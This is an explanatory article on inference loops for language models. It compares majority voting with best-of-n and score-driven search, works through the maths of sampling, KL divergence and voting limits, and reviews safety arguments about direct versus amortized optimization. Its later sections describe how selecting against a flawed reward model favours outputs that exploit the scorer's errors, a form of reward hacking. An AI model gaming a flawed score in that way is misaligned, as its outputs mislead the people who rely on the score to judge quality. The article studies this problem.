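# Majority Voting and Score-Driven Search: Which Inference Loops Add Optimization Pressure

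## What are the two kinds of loop, and why does the difference matter?

An inference loop runs a trained language model many times on one question and turns the outputs into a single result. This takes more computing per question without changing the model, and the result is often better than a single run would give.

Two kinds of loop are widely used. The first, called majority voting or self-consistency, returns the most common answer among the model's outputs. The second uses something outside the model to score every output, then either returns the highest-scoring output or uses it as the starting point for new attempts. Best-of-n selection is the simplest version of the second kind; tree search and evolutionary search are more elaborate.

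OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results for both kinds on the same exam. The model was o1, an early system trained to reason at length before answering, and the exam was the 2024 AIME, a set of 15 problems for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. With one output per problem o1 averaged 74%. A vote among 64 outputs brought that to 83%, and picking from 1,000 outputs with a learned scoring function brought it to 93%. (The second loop had about sixteen times as many outputs to work with, so the gap between 83 and 93 can't all go to the credit of scoring.)

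The two loops do quite different things to a model's outputs, and some arguments about the safety of language models depend on which one is running. A table of exam results doesn't show this difference, because there the loops appear to do the same thing with different amounts of compute.

### A model as a source of random samples

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the output is complete. The complete output is called a *sample*. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can give a different sample each time.

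The usual dial for the amount of chance is *temperature*. For each token $i$ the model computes a raw number $z_i$, and the sampling program turns these numbers into probabilities with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to about 0.69 and 0.31 at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time (greedy decoding), and all the samples come out the same. Both loops need samples that differ, so they run the model at a temperature above zero. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the voting method, using temperatures of 0.5 for two models and 0.7 for the other two.

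A sample often contains a stretch of reasoning and then a *final answer*. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to close with the words "The answer is", and a short program then read off whatever followed. Two samples can reason along different lines and still end in the same place. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that end in a given answer, whatever reasoning $r$ led there, gives the probability of that answer:

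$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r, a)$$

The full set of these probabilities is the *answer distribution*. For example, a model's samples on a question with four possible answers might end in A with probability 0.50, B with 0.30, C with 0.19 and D with 0.01. The *modal answer* is the one with the highest probability, here A, whether or not it is correct. Greedy decoding may not produce the modal answer, because it follows a single path of locally likely tokens, while the 0.50 for A is a total over many paths.

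An *external score* is a number that rates an output on some basis other than how often the model gives the same answer. It can be the number of test cases a program passes or a measurement of how fast the program runs. For tasks with no mechanical check, developers often train a second neural network, called a reward model, to estimate how good an output is. Some reward models score only the final answer, while others score each step of the reasoning. In every case, the loop uses a *proxy score* that imperfectly tracks the *true quality* its designers want. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still be broken.

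One more tool is useful, a measure of how far a loop has moved the outputs away from what the model would have given unaided. If $P$ is the distribution of a single sample's answer and $Q$ the distribution of the answer the loop returns, the *KL divergence* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_a Q(a) \ln \frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they match. It is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2. If a model answers "yes" half the time and a loop raises that to 90%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats, or 0.53 bits.

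A loop that raised "no" to 90% would have exactly the same KL divergence, because KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. *Optimization pressure* also depends on direction, since it is how strongly a procedure shifts outputs toward high values of a particular score, compared with a single sample from the model.

### The two loops, step by step

A majority vote goes like this:

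1. Draw n samples from the model.
2. Read off the final answer of each.
3. Group the samples by final answer and count each group.
4. Return the answer with the largest group.

If $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$, the loop returns $\arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The word "majority" is used loosely here, because an answer with 30 votes out of 100 wins if no other answer has more. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), which writes out the common loops as algorithms, more accurately calls the last stage a "plurality vote".

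The method needs no second model, extra training or human labels, but it does need answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays on the same subject will almost never match, and Wang and colleagues note that voting over open-ended text would first require a way to measure whether two outputs agree.

Best-of-n starts the same way and then departs:

1. Draw n samples from the model.
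2. Compute an external score for each.
3. Return the sample with the highest score.

An optimizing search loop feeds the highest-scoring candidates back to the model to extend or alter, scores the results and repeats. In tree search the candidates are usually unfinished, such as the first few steps of a proof, while evolutionary search more often works on finished ones.

Scoring also works where there is no obvious way to hold a vote. OpenAI ran a version of o1 with extra training in programming under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system sampled many more than 50 programs and chose which to submit using the public test cases, test cases the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points. OpenAI estimates that submitting 50 programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average.

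Score-driven search selects outputs with high reward. Majority voting uses no reward, and it counts a well-reasoned sample the same as a sloppy one that reaches the same answer. Textbooks tend to group the two because both begin by drawing samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers best-of-n, self-consistency and tree search together and describes them all as searching over possible outputs and selecting those with high reward. That description suits best-of-n and tree search but fits self-consistency poorly, because self-consistency is majority voting.

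*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gets closer when it calls self-consistency "a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution". Agreement stands in for correctness, on the assumption that sound reasoning converges on one answer more often than faulty reasoning does. If many samples share a misconception, the assumption fails. (Picking the largest count is still picking a maximum, and whether that makes a vote an optimizer too depends on the definition of the word.)

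*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently. It separates methods that combine finished samples from methods in which a verifier, a model trained to estimate whether a solution or a step is correct, steers the reasoning as it happens. Combining finished samples can't help if the model almost never produces a correct one. A verifier can steer the model toward correct answers it would rarely reach alone, but the verifier's errors may steer all the attempts toward similar wrong solutions.

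That division groups best-of-n with voting, since both wait for finished samples. But whether a loop uses an external score seems more important for optimization pressure. If the score is flawed, picking the highest-scoring of a thousand finished samples already favours samples that exploit the flaw.

### What a loop can put back

AI safety researchers have long worried about systems that choose what to do by comparing options against an objective. If the objective is slightly wrong, a system that compares options powerfully enough will tend to pick the ones where the error matters most. A language model that produces a single sample need not work this way. Training has made some outputs likely and others unlikely, and at run time the model may apply what it has learned without listing and ranking alternatives. Some researchers see this as a reason to think such a model is less *goal-directed*,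 meaning less inclined to select outputs because they tend to bring about a particular result.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) gives an argument for expecting models to be like this. Vendrov defines search as a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one, and counts a process as more search-like when it evaluates more candidates. Earlier writers had argued that training favours compact programs, and that a search procedure with a simple objective is a very compact way to encode complicated behaviour.

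Vendrov replies that this leaves out the computation and memory needed to run the program. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters of a network that has a fixed amount of both for each pass. Every candidate the network evaluates therefore uses computation that could have gone into better rules of thumb, so training is likely to produce a bundle of such rules.

Vendrov states several limits to the argument. In domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, there may be no good heuristics to learn, and search could still do better. The argument also doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour without search. A thermostat, for example, steers toward a temperature without comparing candidates. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments to the definition of search. He argued that skilled problem-solvers, including humans,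 spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and very little on enumerating options, so a network might do search in the sense that matters without evaluating many candidates.

None of this settles what happens inside a network, but that uncertainty matters less for a loop around one. A program that scores 1,000 samples and returns the best is search by Vendrov's definition because an engineer wrote it to search. Arguments about what gradient descent favours don't apply to code that someone adds after training.

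### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) offers the terms that best fit this distinction. *Direct optimization* means working out the best response to each case when it comes up. Millidge's standard example is a game program that, before each move, builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position and picks the move that leads to the best results. *Amortized optimization* means learning a mapping from problems to solutions in advance, from a large set of examples, and then applying it. The learning takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses, hence the term, which statistics borrowed from accounting.

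One of the commenters on the post put the contrast into formulas. With a score $S$ in place of the commenter's loss, a direct optimizer given problem $x$ returns

$$\arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{A}} S(x, y)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses it can examine. An amortized optimizer returns $f_{\hat\phi}(x)$, the output of a function whose parameters $\hat\phi$ training has already fixed. Optimization did take place, but it took place earlier, over the parameters and across the whole set of training examples.

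According to Millidge, the difference between direct and amortized optimizers grows with computing power. With unlimited compute, a direct optimizer finds the optimal solution, while an amortized optimizer only reaches the best possible estimate of what solutions look like given its training data. Millidge's example is asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to solve AI alignment. The training data contain no such book, only people's guesses at what it might say, so a better model of the data produces better imitations of those guesses.

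Millidge's safety claims follow from those limits. With enough compute, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, so its safety depends almost entirely on getting the objective right. Extra compute makes an amortized system fit the same distribution more closely. If dangerous outputs are improbable in that distribution, more compute should make the system safer, and the main risk is that it generalizes wrongly.

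These claims are weaker than they look. One commenter pointed out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, extra compute mostly goes into gathering more experience. The training data then grow to include whatever the system finds, quite possibly including the solutions a direct optimizer would have found. Another commenter observed that almost any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution, so a system isn't benign just because it fits that description.

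A single sample from a newer model may well include some comparing of options. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to try a different approach when its current one was failing, and Millidge had earlier suggested in a footnote that step-by-step reasoning draws a very basic kind of direct optimization out of a language model. The sensible question is therefore how much a loop adds to a single sample, and the definition of optimization pressure includes that comparison.

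DragonGod (2023), in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, prefers to see direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum, and many real systems mix them. In AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, a learned network suggests promising moves and a search compares them. Best-of-n has the same structure, with a language model proposing outputs and a scorer comparing them. One reader of Millidge's post thought it quite likely that people would build direct optimizers outside the network, on top of amortized ones.

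Score-driven search uses extra samples to find a higher score, while majority voting uses them to better estimate which answer the model is already most likely to give. Voting is therefore much nearer to the amortized end of the spectrum.

The model in the earlier example answers A with probability 0.50, B with 0.30, C with 0.19 and D with 0.01. If an external scorer ranks D first, the two loops treat D differently. Whether that counts for or against either loop depends on why the scorer ranked D first. D may be a correct answer that the model rarely reaches, or a wrong answer with some feature that the scorer overrates.

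## What does a majority vote compute, and where do its gains stop?

A majority vote on the example question will almost never return D, however highly a scorer rates it, because the model gives D only once in a hundred samples. The vote nearly always returns A, and does so more reliably as the number of samples grows, so extra samples help if A is correct and do harm if it isn't.

### The original method and its results

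Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a word problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B model subtracted 20 from 60, left out the second stop and answered 40. In one random sample, it subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25.

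These two samples count as two votes for 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct solutions agree more often than mistaken ones. The method depends on this assumption, which holds for some questions but not others.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reports results averaged over ten runs, each with 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single greedy answer and 74.4% with a majority vote. The much smaller UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. PaLM-540B also gained less on commonsense questions, rising from 79.0% to 80.7%. In most cases, the first 5 or 10 samples brought most of the improvement. These figures date from 2022, before developers trained models to reason at length, so they are not a guide to current systems.

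A program can also return whichever of the 40 samples the model gives the highest probability, without counting answers. Wang and colleagues tried this with a version of GPT-3, and it helped far less than voting with the same number of samples. The reason may be that models give about the same probability to all their solutions, correct or not, as PaLM-540B did after an adjustment for length. Weighting each of PaLM-540B's votes by this adjusted probability gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the 74.4% from a plain count.

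Ranking by probability looks for the largest single term in the sum that defines $P(a)$, while voting estimates the whole sum.

### What extra samples change

If a model gives answer $a$ with probability $P(a)$, the share of samples that end in $a$ approaches $P(a)$ as the number of samples grows. The vote returns the answer with the largest share, so it converges on the model's most probable answer. More samples make the estimate less random but don't change $P(a)$, which depends only on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

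The running example shows how fast this happens. Give each sample +1 if it ends in A, −1 if it ends in B and 0 otherwise, and the total is A's lead over B. One sample adds $0.50 - 0.30 = 0.20$ to the lead on average, with a variance of $0.50 + 0.30 - 0.20^2 = 0.76$ and so a standard deviation of about 0.87. After $n$ samples the average lead is $0.20n$ and its standard deviation is $0.87\sqrt{n}$. With more than a few samples the lead roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives

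$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.20\,n}{0.87\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi(0.23\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Counting a tie as half a win, A beats B in about 87% of votes at 25 samples and 99% at 100. C rarely comes first, so these are also close to the vote's accuracy if A is correct.

| Samples | Accuracy if A is correct | Accuracy if B is correct |
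|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 25 | about 87% | about 13% |
| 100 | about 99% | about 1% |

The procedure is the same in both columns. If B is correct, a single sample has a 30% chance of producing it, and the vote removes that chance.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, give a bound for the general case. Write $\Delta$ for the gap, meaning the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of its closest rival. If $\Delta$ is positive, the vote returns the correct answer with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

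$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

No analysis can remove the square, because for some answer distributions a vote over $1/\Delta^2$ or fewer samples still fails a fixed share of the time.

The gap is squared because the expected lead grows in proportion to $n$, while the random scatter around it grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The lead therefore overtakes the scatter at about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, which is 25 for a gap of 0.20 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.02. For 99% reliability at a gap of 0.20, the bound gives about 230 samples, more than the 100 in the table, because it has to hold for every distribution with that gap. When the most likely answer is wrong, the same calculation gives the number of samples that makes the vote nearly certain to choose it.

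*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) omits this half and lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of majority voting. That is roughly true for questions where the model's most common answer is correct. The guide also points out that the correct answer can win the vote even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are spread out enough that none of them reaches 30%.

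### Where benchmark accuracy levels off

A benchmark usually contains some questions whose modal answer is correct and some whose modal answer is wrong. As the number of samples grows, majority-vote accuracy goes to 100% on the first group and to zero on the second, so the overall score approaches the share of questions in the first group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove this and call the limit the modal ceiling. Coverage has no such ceiling, because enough samples will include the correct answer if the model gives it with any probability above zero.

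Two sets of released samples show the gap between the accuracy of a majority vote and coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample. The first set holds up to 10,000 samples per question from Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. A single sample was right 77% of the time, the vote levelled off at 87%, and coverage reached 100%. The second set holds 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely changed after that, while coverage climbed to 88%.

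Voting added 10 points in one case and 18 in the other before its gains stopped. Bay and Yearick propose that the vote settles after a number of samples on the order of the "effective number of answers", $1/\sum_a P(a)^2$. This is about 13 for the median MATH-500 problem. The rule does poorly on the running example, where the effective number is only 2.7 but the vote needs 25 samples to pick A 87% of the time. The gap between the top two answers seems to be a better predictor.

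The coverage figures also count samples that reach the right final answer by luck. Random guessing among four options would cover 99.9% of questions in 24 tries. Luck matters less when the answer is a number, but it could still produce some correct answers in 10,000 attempts. The gap between the majority vote's accuracy and coverage is therefore an upper limit on what a better selection method could gain.

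Varying the prompt can raise coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, added ideas from a pool of four models to GPT-4o-mini's prompts, and coverage on competition maths at 100 samples rose from 73% to 79%. But when a vote chose the answer, varied prompts brought no consistent gain over repeating one prompt. The vote is correct only if the correct answer is the most common one, and varying the prompt may take samples away from that answer as easily as from wrong ones.

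### Questions on which voting backfires

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. With 64 samples per question, the vote did worse than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

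Both results can hold because a vote can't lower accuracy on a question by more than the model's single-sample accuracy. The vote can lose at most 10 points on a question that a single sample gets right 10% of the time, but it can gain 60 points on one that a single sample gets right 40% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. The largest gains on single questions were 66 points for one model and 70 for the other, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

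Bahuguna looked at 47 of the questions first, predicted that voting would backfire on at least a third of the other 151, and then tested the prediction on them. Making the prediction before the test reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern.

Still, the headline percentages make voting look worse than it is. With enough samples, voting must lower accuracy on every question where the model is sometimes right but more often gives one particular wrong answer. A model that is right a third of the time will have many such questions. The percentages also count a loss of 2 points the same as a loss of 40. Voting on all 198 questions gives higher average accuracy than never voting.

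Varying the number of samples by question could improve accuracy further. Bahuguna calculated that knowing in advance how many samples to use on each question would raise Qwen's accuracy by about 14 points over a single sample, or more likely 10 to 12 after correcting for using the same samples to choose that number and to score the result. Voting on every question gained 2.7 points. To get closer to that ceiling without knowing the answers, Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least three quarters of them share it, and otherwise holds the full vote. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of voting on every question.

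Adding samples can also lower a vote's average accuracy. Bahuguna cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that accuracy can rise at first and then fall. Suppose every question on a benchmark has two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. A single sample scores 62.5% on average. A vote among 9 samples scores about 68%, because accuracy rises quickly on the easy questions and falls slowly on the hard ones, where the model is wrong only slightly more often than it is right. With 101 samples the score drops to about 58%, and it approaches 50% as more are added.

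The papers by Bay and Yearick and by Bahuguna are preprints, though a workshop accepted an early version of the second, and their models are small or a few years old. Llama-3-8B scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. GPQA's wrong options are also deliberately plausible, which makes it easier for samples to agree on one of them. Bahuguna wanted to repeat the test on three reasoning models but couldn't on a small budget. The provider didn't offer one of them, and the other two often reached their output limit before answering.

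### Results for reasoning models

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 maths contests. Across the three models, a majority vote among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have helped in the other 57%.

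They also checked whether further sampling would correct the vote. For each question, they drew eight more solutions from the same model and overturned the vote if at least five agreed on a different answer. This rarely happened, and it never happened when they required seven. The new solutions usually confirmed the original vote. When the original vote was wrong, the new solutions most often didn't agree on any answer strongly enough to replace it.

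Training in extended reasoning could affect voting in two ways. It makes models right more often, but it might also make their mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, separated these effects with Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the model's parameters. The measure was the chance that two wrong samples on the same question give the same wrong answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, that chance is

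$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if three wrong samples say 12 and a fourth says 15, then $C = 6/12 = 0.5$.

Althoubi tested two sizes of the model on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, $C$ rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Several of the individual differences could be noise, so the evidence is mainly their consistent direction. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons limited to questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Without this limit, the two modes would be compared on different questions, and those from the reasoning mode would probably be harder because it makes fewer mistakes.

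Reasoning made wrong answers scatter less, which hurts a majority vote. But it also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%, and the spread of errors matters most on those questions. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

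Stronger models gain less from voting. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for votes among five samples on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.1% to 98.0%. The paper concludes that frontier models' errors on this test are deterministic, because on most of the questions they missed, they chose the same wrong option all five times.

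A single GPT-5 sample missed about 28 questions, and the vote recovered 18 of them without losing any, so nearly two thirds of the original errors were random. The remaining ten or so were systematic. Small models gained more from the vote, by 3.9 to 4.9 points, but it also replaced many of their correct answers with wrong ones. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 98 questions and lost 58.

Voting helps less with agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and act on what they find along the way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a gain of 0 to 2 points from a vote among three runs. An early wrong action commits a run to a wrong course, and separate runs often end in the same wrong answer. It was more useful to answer only when all three runs agreed, which raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models but left around 40% of questions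 unanswered.

### Random error, systematic error and the jury theorem

A majority vote removes random error, which differs from one sample to the next, but reinforces systematic error, which most samples share. Condorcet's jury theorem describes both effects for a group choosing between two options, one of them correct, when each voter independently has the same probability of being right. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if that probability is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below.

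Repeated samples from one model meet the independence condition well. Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions on MATH-500 and found that the model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions. But all samples for a question share one success rate, and on some questions that rate is below one half.

Over a whole benchmark, this looks like correlation between voters. Two samples on the same question tend to be right together or wrong together, because the question is as hard for one as for the other. Bay and Yearick put this correlation between 0.41 and 0.61 for the Llama-3 models on GSM8K and on a harder maths set. If $s$ is a model's average accuracy on two-option questions and $\rho$ is the correlation, then the accuracy of a very large vote is roughly

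$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{\rho\,s(1-s)}}\right)$$

With $s = 0.65$ and $\rho = 0.3$, this comes to about 72%. Applying the original theorem to the 65% average would give 100%.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one only needs more votes than any other, so a vote can do better than the two-option formula suggests. In the MATH-500 samples, the correct answer won more than half the votes on 20% of the problems but was the most common answer on 45%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, with its errors spread across many different answers.

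Systematic error also makes agreement a poor sign of correctness. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GSM8K answers were more often right when more samples agreed on them, and suggested using agreement to measure confidence. The link is much weaker on hard questions. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed in Bahuguna's experiment, the answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama was right slightly more often when its samples were split.

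Larger models have the same problem. Althoubi cites Ding's finding, from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), that OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. (The figure is approximate because students on a graduate course supplied the runs and didn't log the exact model versions.) Shuffling the answer options cut the vote's accuracy from 50% to 29%, a sign that some of the agreement came from a shared preference for certain positions in the list.

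Bahuguna cites a test of newer models by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded versions of the same financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent across the versions. Although this test reworded the questions rather than drawing repeated samples, it suggests the same kind of stable mistake.

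An obvious remedy is to let different models vote, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The benefit depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If the average correlation between pairs of voters is $\rho$, then $n$ voters are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement by Kohli of nine models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula those nine are worth 2.2 independent voters.

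*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports a small direct test on 46 GPQA questions. When gpt-4.1 and each of three Claude models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. With Claude Opus 4.7, this happened on 6 of the 12 questions both models missed, where chance predicts about 27%. That difference could be luck, but the excess was statistically significant for the two smaller Claude models. Shared training data could explain the excess, and so could faulty questions, since all four models sometimes agreed on an answer that differed from the official one.

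Having a model solve the problem by a different method may help more than having a different model vote. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to compute the answer, ran them, and replaced the original vote when at least six agreed on a different answer. This corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and overturned no correct ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from running code and how much from approaching the problem differently.

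## What does choosing the highest-scoring sample do to a model's answers?

Answer D in the running example turns up once in a hundred samples, which is too rare to win a vote. But if the scorer ranks D above the other answers, best-of-n returns D whenever at least one of its $n$ samples gives that answer, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. That is 1% for a single sample, 10% for 10 samples, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

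This increase is the reason to use best-of-n when D is a rare correct answer, but if D is a wrong answer that the scorer overrates, the loop makes a one-in-a-hundred mistake nearly certain.

### How selection favours the upper tail

To see where best-of-n moves the probability, rank everything the model might output by score and give each output a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of $n$ samples lands below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is

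$$p_n(u) = n u^{n-1}$$

The best of $n$ samples has an average percentile of $n/(n+1)$, which is the 50th percentile for a single sample, the 91st for the best of 10 and the 99th for the best of 100.

The density is highest at the top, where it equals $n$, so no output can become more than $n$ times as likely as in a single sample. If a model produces a dangerous output once in a million samples, best-of-100 returns it at most once in ten thousand runs, even if the scorer ranks it first.

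In the running example, suppose the scorer ranks D first, then A, B and C. Best-of-n returns A if no sample ends in D and at least one ends in A, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.49^n$.

| Samples | Chance of returning D | Chance of returning A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 6 | 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | under 1% |

If A is the correct answer, accuracy rises from 50% to 93% within six samples, because the scorer correctly ranks A above B and C. With more samples, D appears often enough to undo the gain, and at 100 samples the loop is less accurate than a single sample. A vote among 100 samples would be right about 99% of the time.

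### What the KL divergence measures

The density also gives the KL divergence between the outputs of best-of-n and those of a single sample:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.40 nats for 10 samples and 3.62 for 100. Once $n$ is large, multiplying the number of samples by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula is exact when every output is individually very unlikely and no two have the same score, which is roughly true of long texts. When some outputs are common, it is only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a tighter bound that depends on the probability $P(y)$ of each output, namely the average of

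$$\ln \frac{1-(1-P(y))^n}{P(y)}$$

over the outputs that best-of-n returns. In the running example with 100 samples, the standard formula gives 3.62 nats and the tighter bound gives 2.88, while the true divergence is about 2.52. However many samples the loop draws, the divergence there can't exceed $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ nats, the value when the loop always returns D. The standard formula keeps growing.

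Neither the standard formula nor the tighter bound measures whether the outputs got better or worse. The standard formula doesn't include the scorer, so a perfect scorer, a flawed one and one that only rewards length would all move a model's essays by about 3.6 nats at 100 samples.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods of optimization. They found that reinforcement learning produces much more divergence than best-of-n does for the same improvement in reward. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

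### Fewer samples than a vote, if the scorer is right

With a correct scorer, best-of-n needs far fewer samples than a vote. Huang, Li and colleagues, whose bound for voting grows with $1/\Delta^2$, prove that best-of-n needs only about $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is again the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. The correct answer must have a probability of at least $\Delta$, so $n$ samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-\Delta)^n$. The chance of success is therefore at least $1-\delta$ whenever

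$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta}$$

For 99% reliability at a gap of 0.20, this bound gives 46 samples, compared with about 230 for the vote. At a gap of 0.02, it gives about 460, compared with 23,000 for the vote.

These bounds express both requirements in terms of the gap, but the number of samples best-of-n needs depends on how often the correct answer appears. If A is correct in the running example and the scorer ranks it first, seven samples give 99% reliability, because each sample has a 50% chance of being A. If D is correct and ranked first instead, best-of-n needs about 460 samples, and no number of samples would make a vote return D reliably.

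The comparison assumes that the scorer gives its highest score only to the correct answer. Huang, Li and colleagues assume that the correct answer is also the model's most probable one, and point out that the answer probabilities would then make a suitable score. That is true, but those probabilities would already identify the answer that majority voting needs extra samples to find.

### The winner's curse

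Real scorers make errors, and selecting the highest score also selects for errors in the output's favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. Several bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

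The simplest model of this treats the score as true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any apparent improvement is real on average. The highest-scoring of 10 samples then has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1, measured in standard deviations of true quality. For the highest-scoring of 100, the averages are 3.5 and 1.8.

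So the score increasingly overstates the improvement, but quality still rises with every extra sample. Gao and colleagues derive this relationship and note that it can't explain their experiments, in which quality eventually fell. Quality falls only when the scorer's errors are worse than uniform noise, such as when they are larger or more frequent among the highest-scoring outputs. The running example has such an error when D is wrong, because the scorer's only serious mistake is about the answer it ranks first.

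### Early measurements of over-optimization

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had already encountered the problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the label. For each test problem, they returned the solution that the verifier ranked highest.

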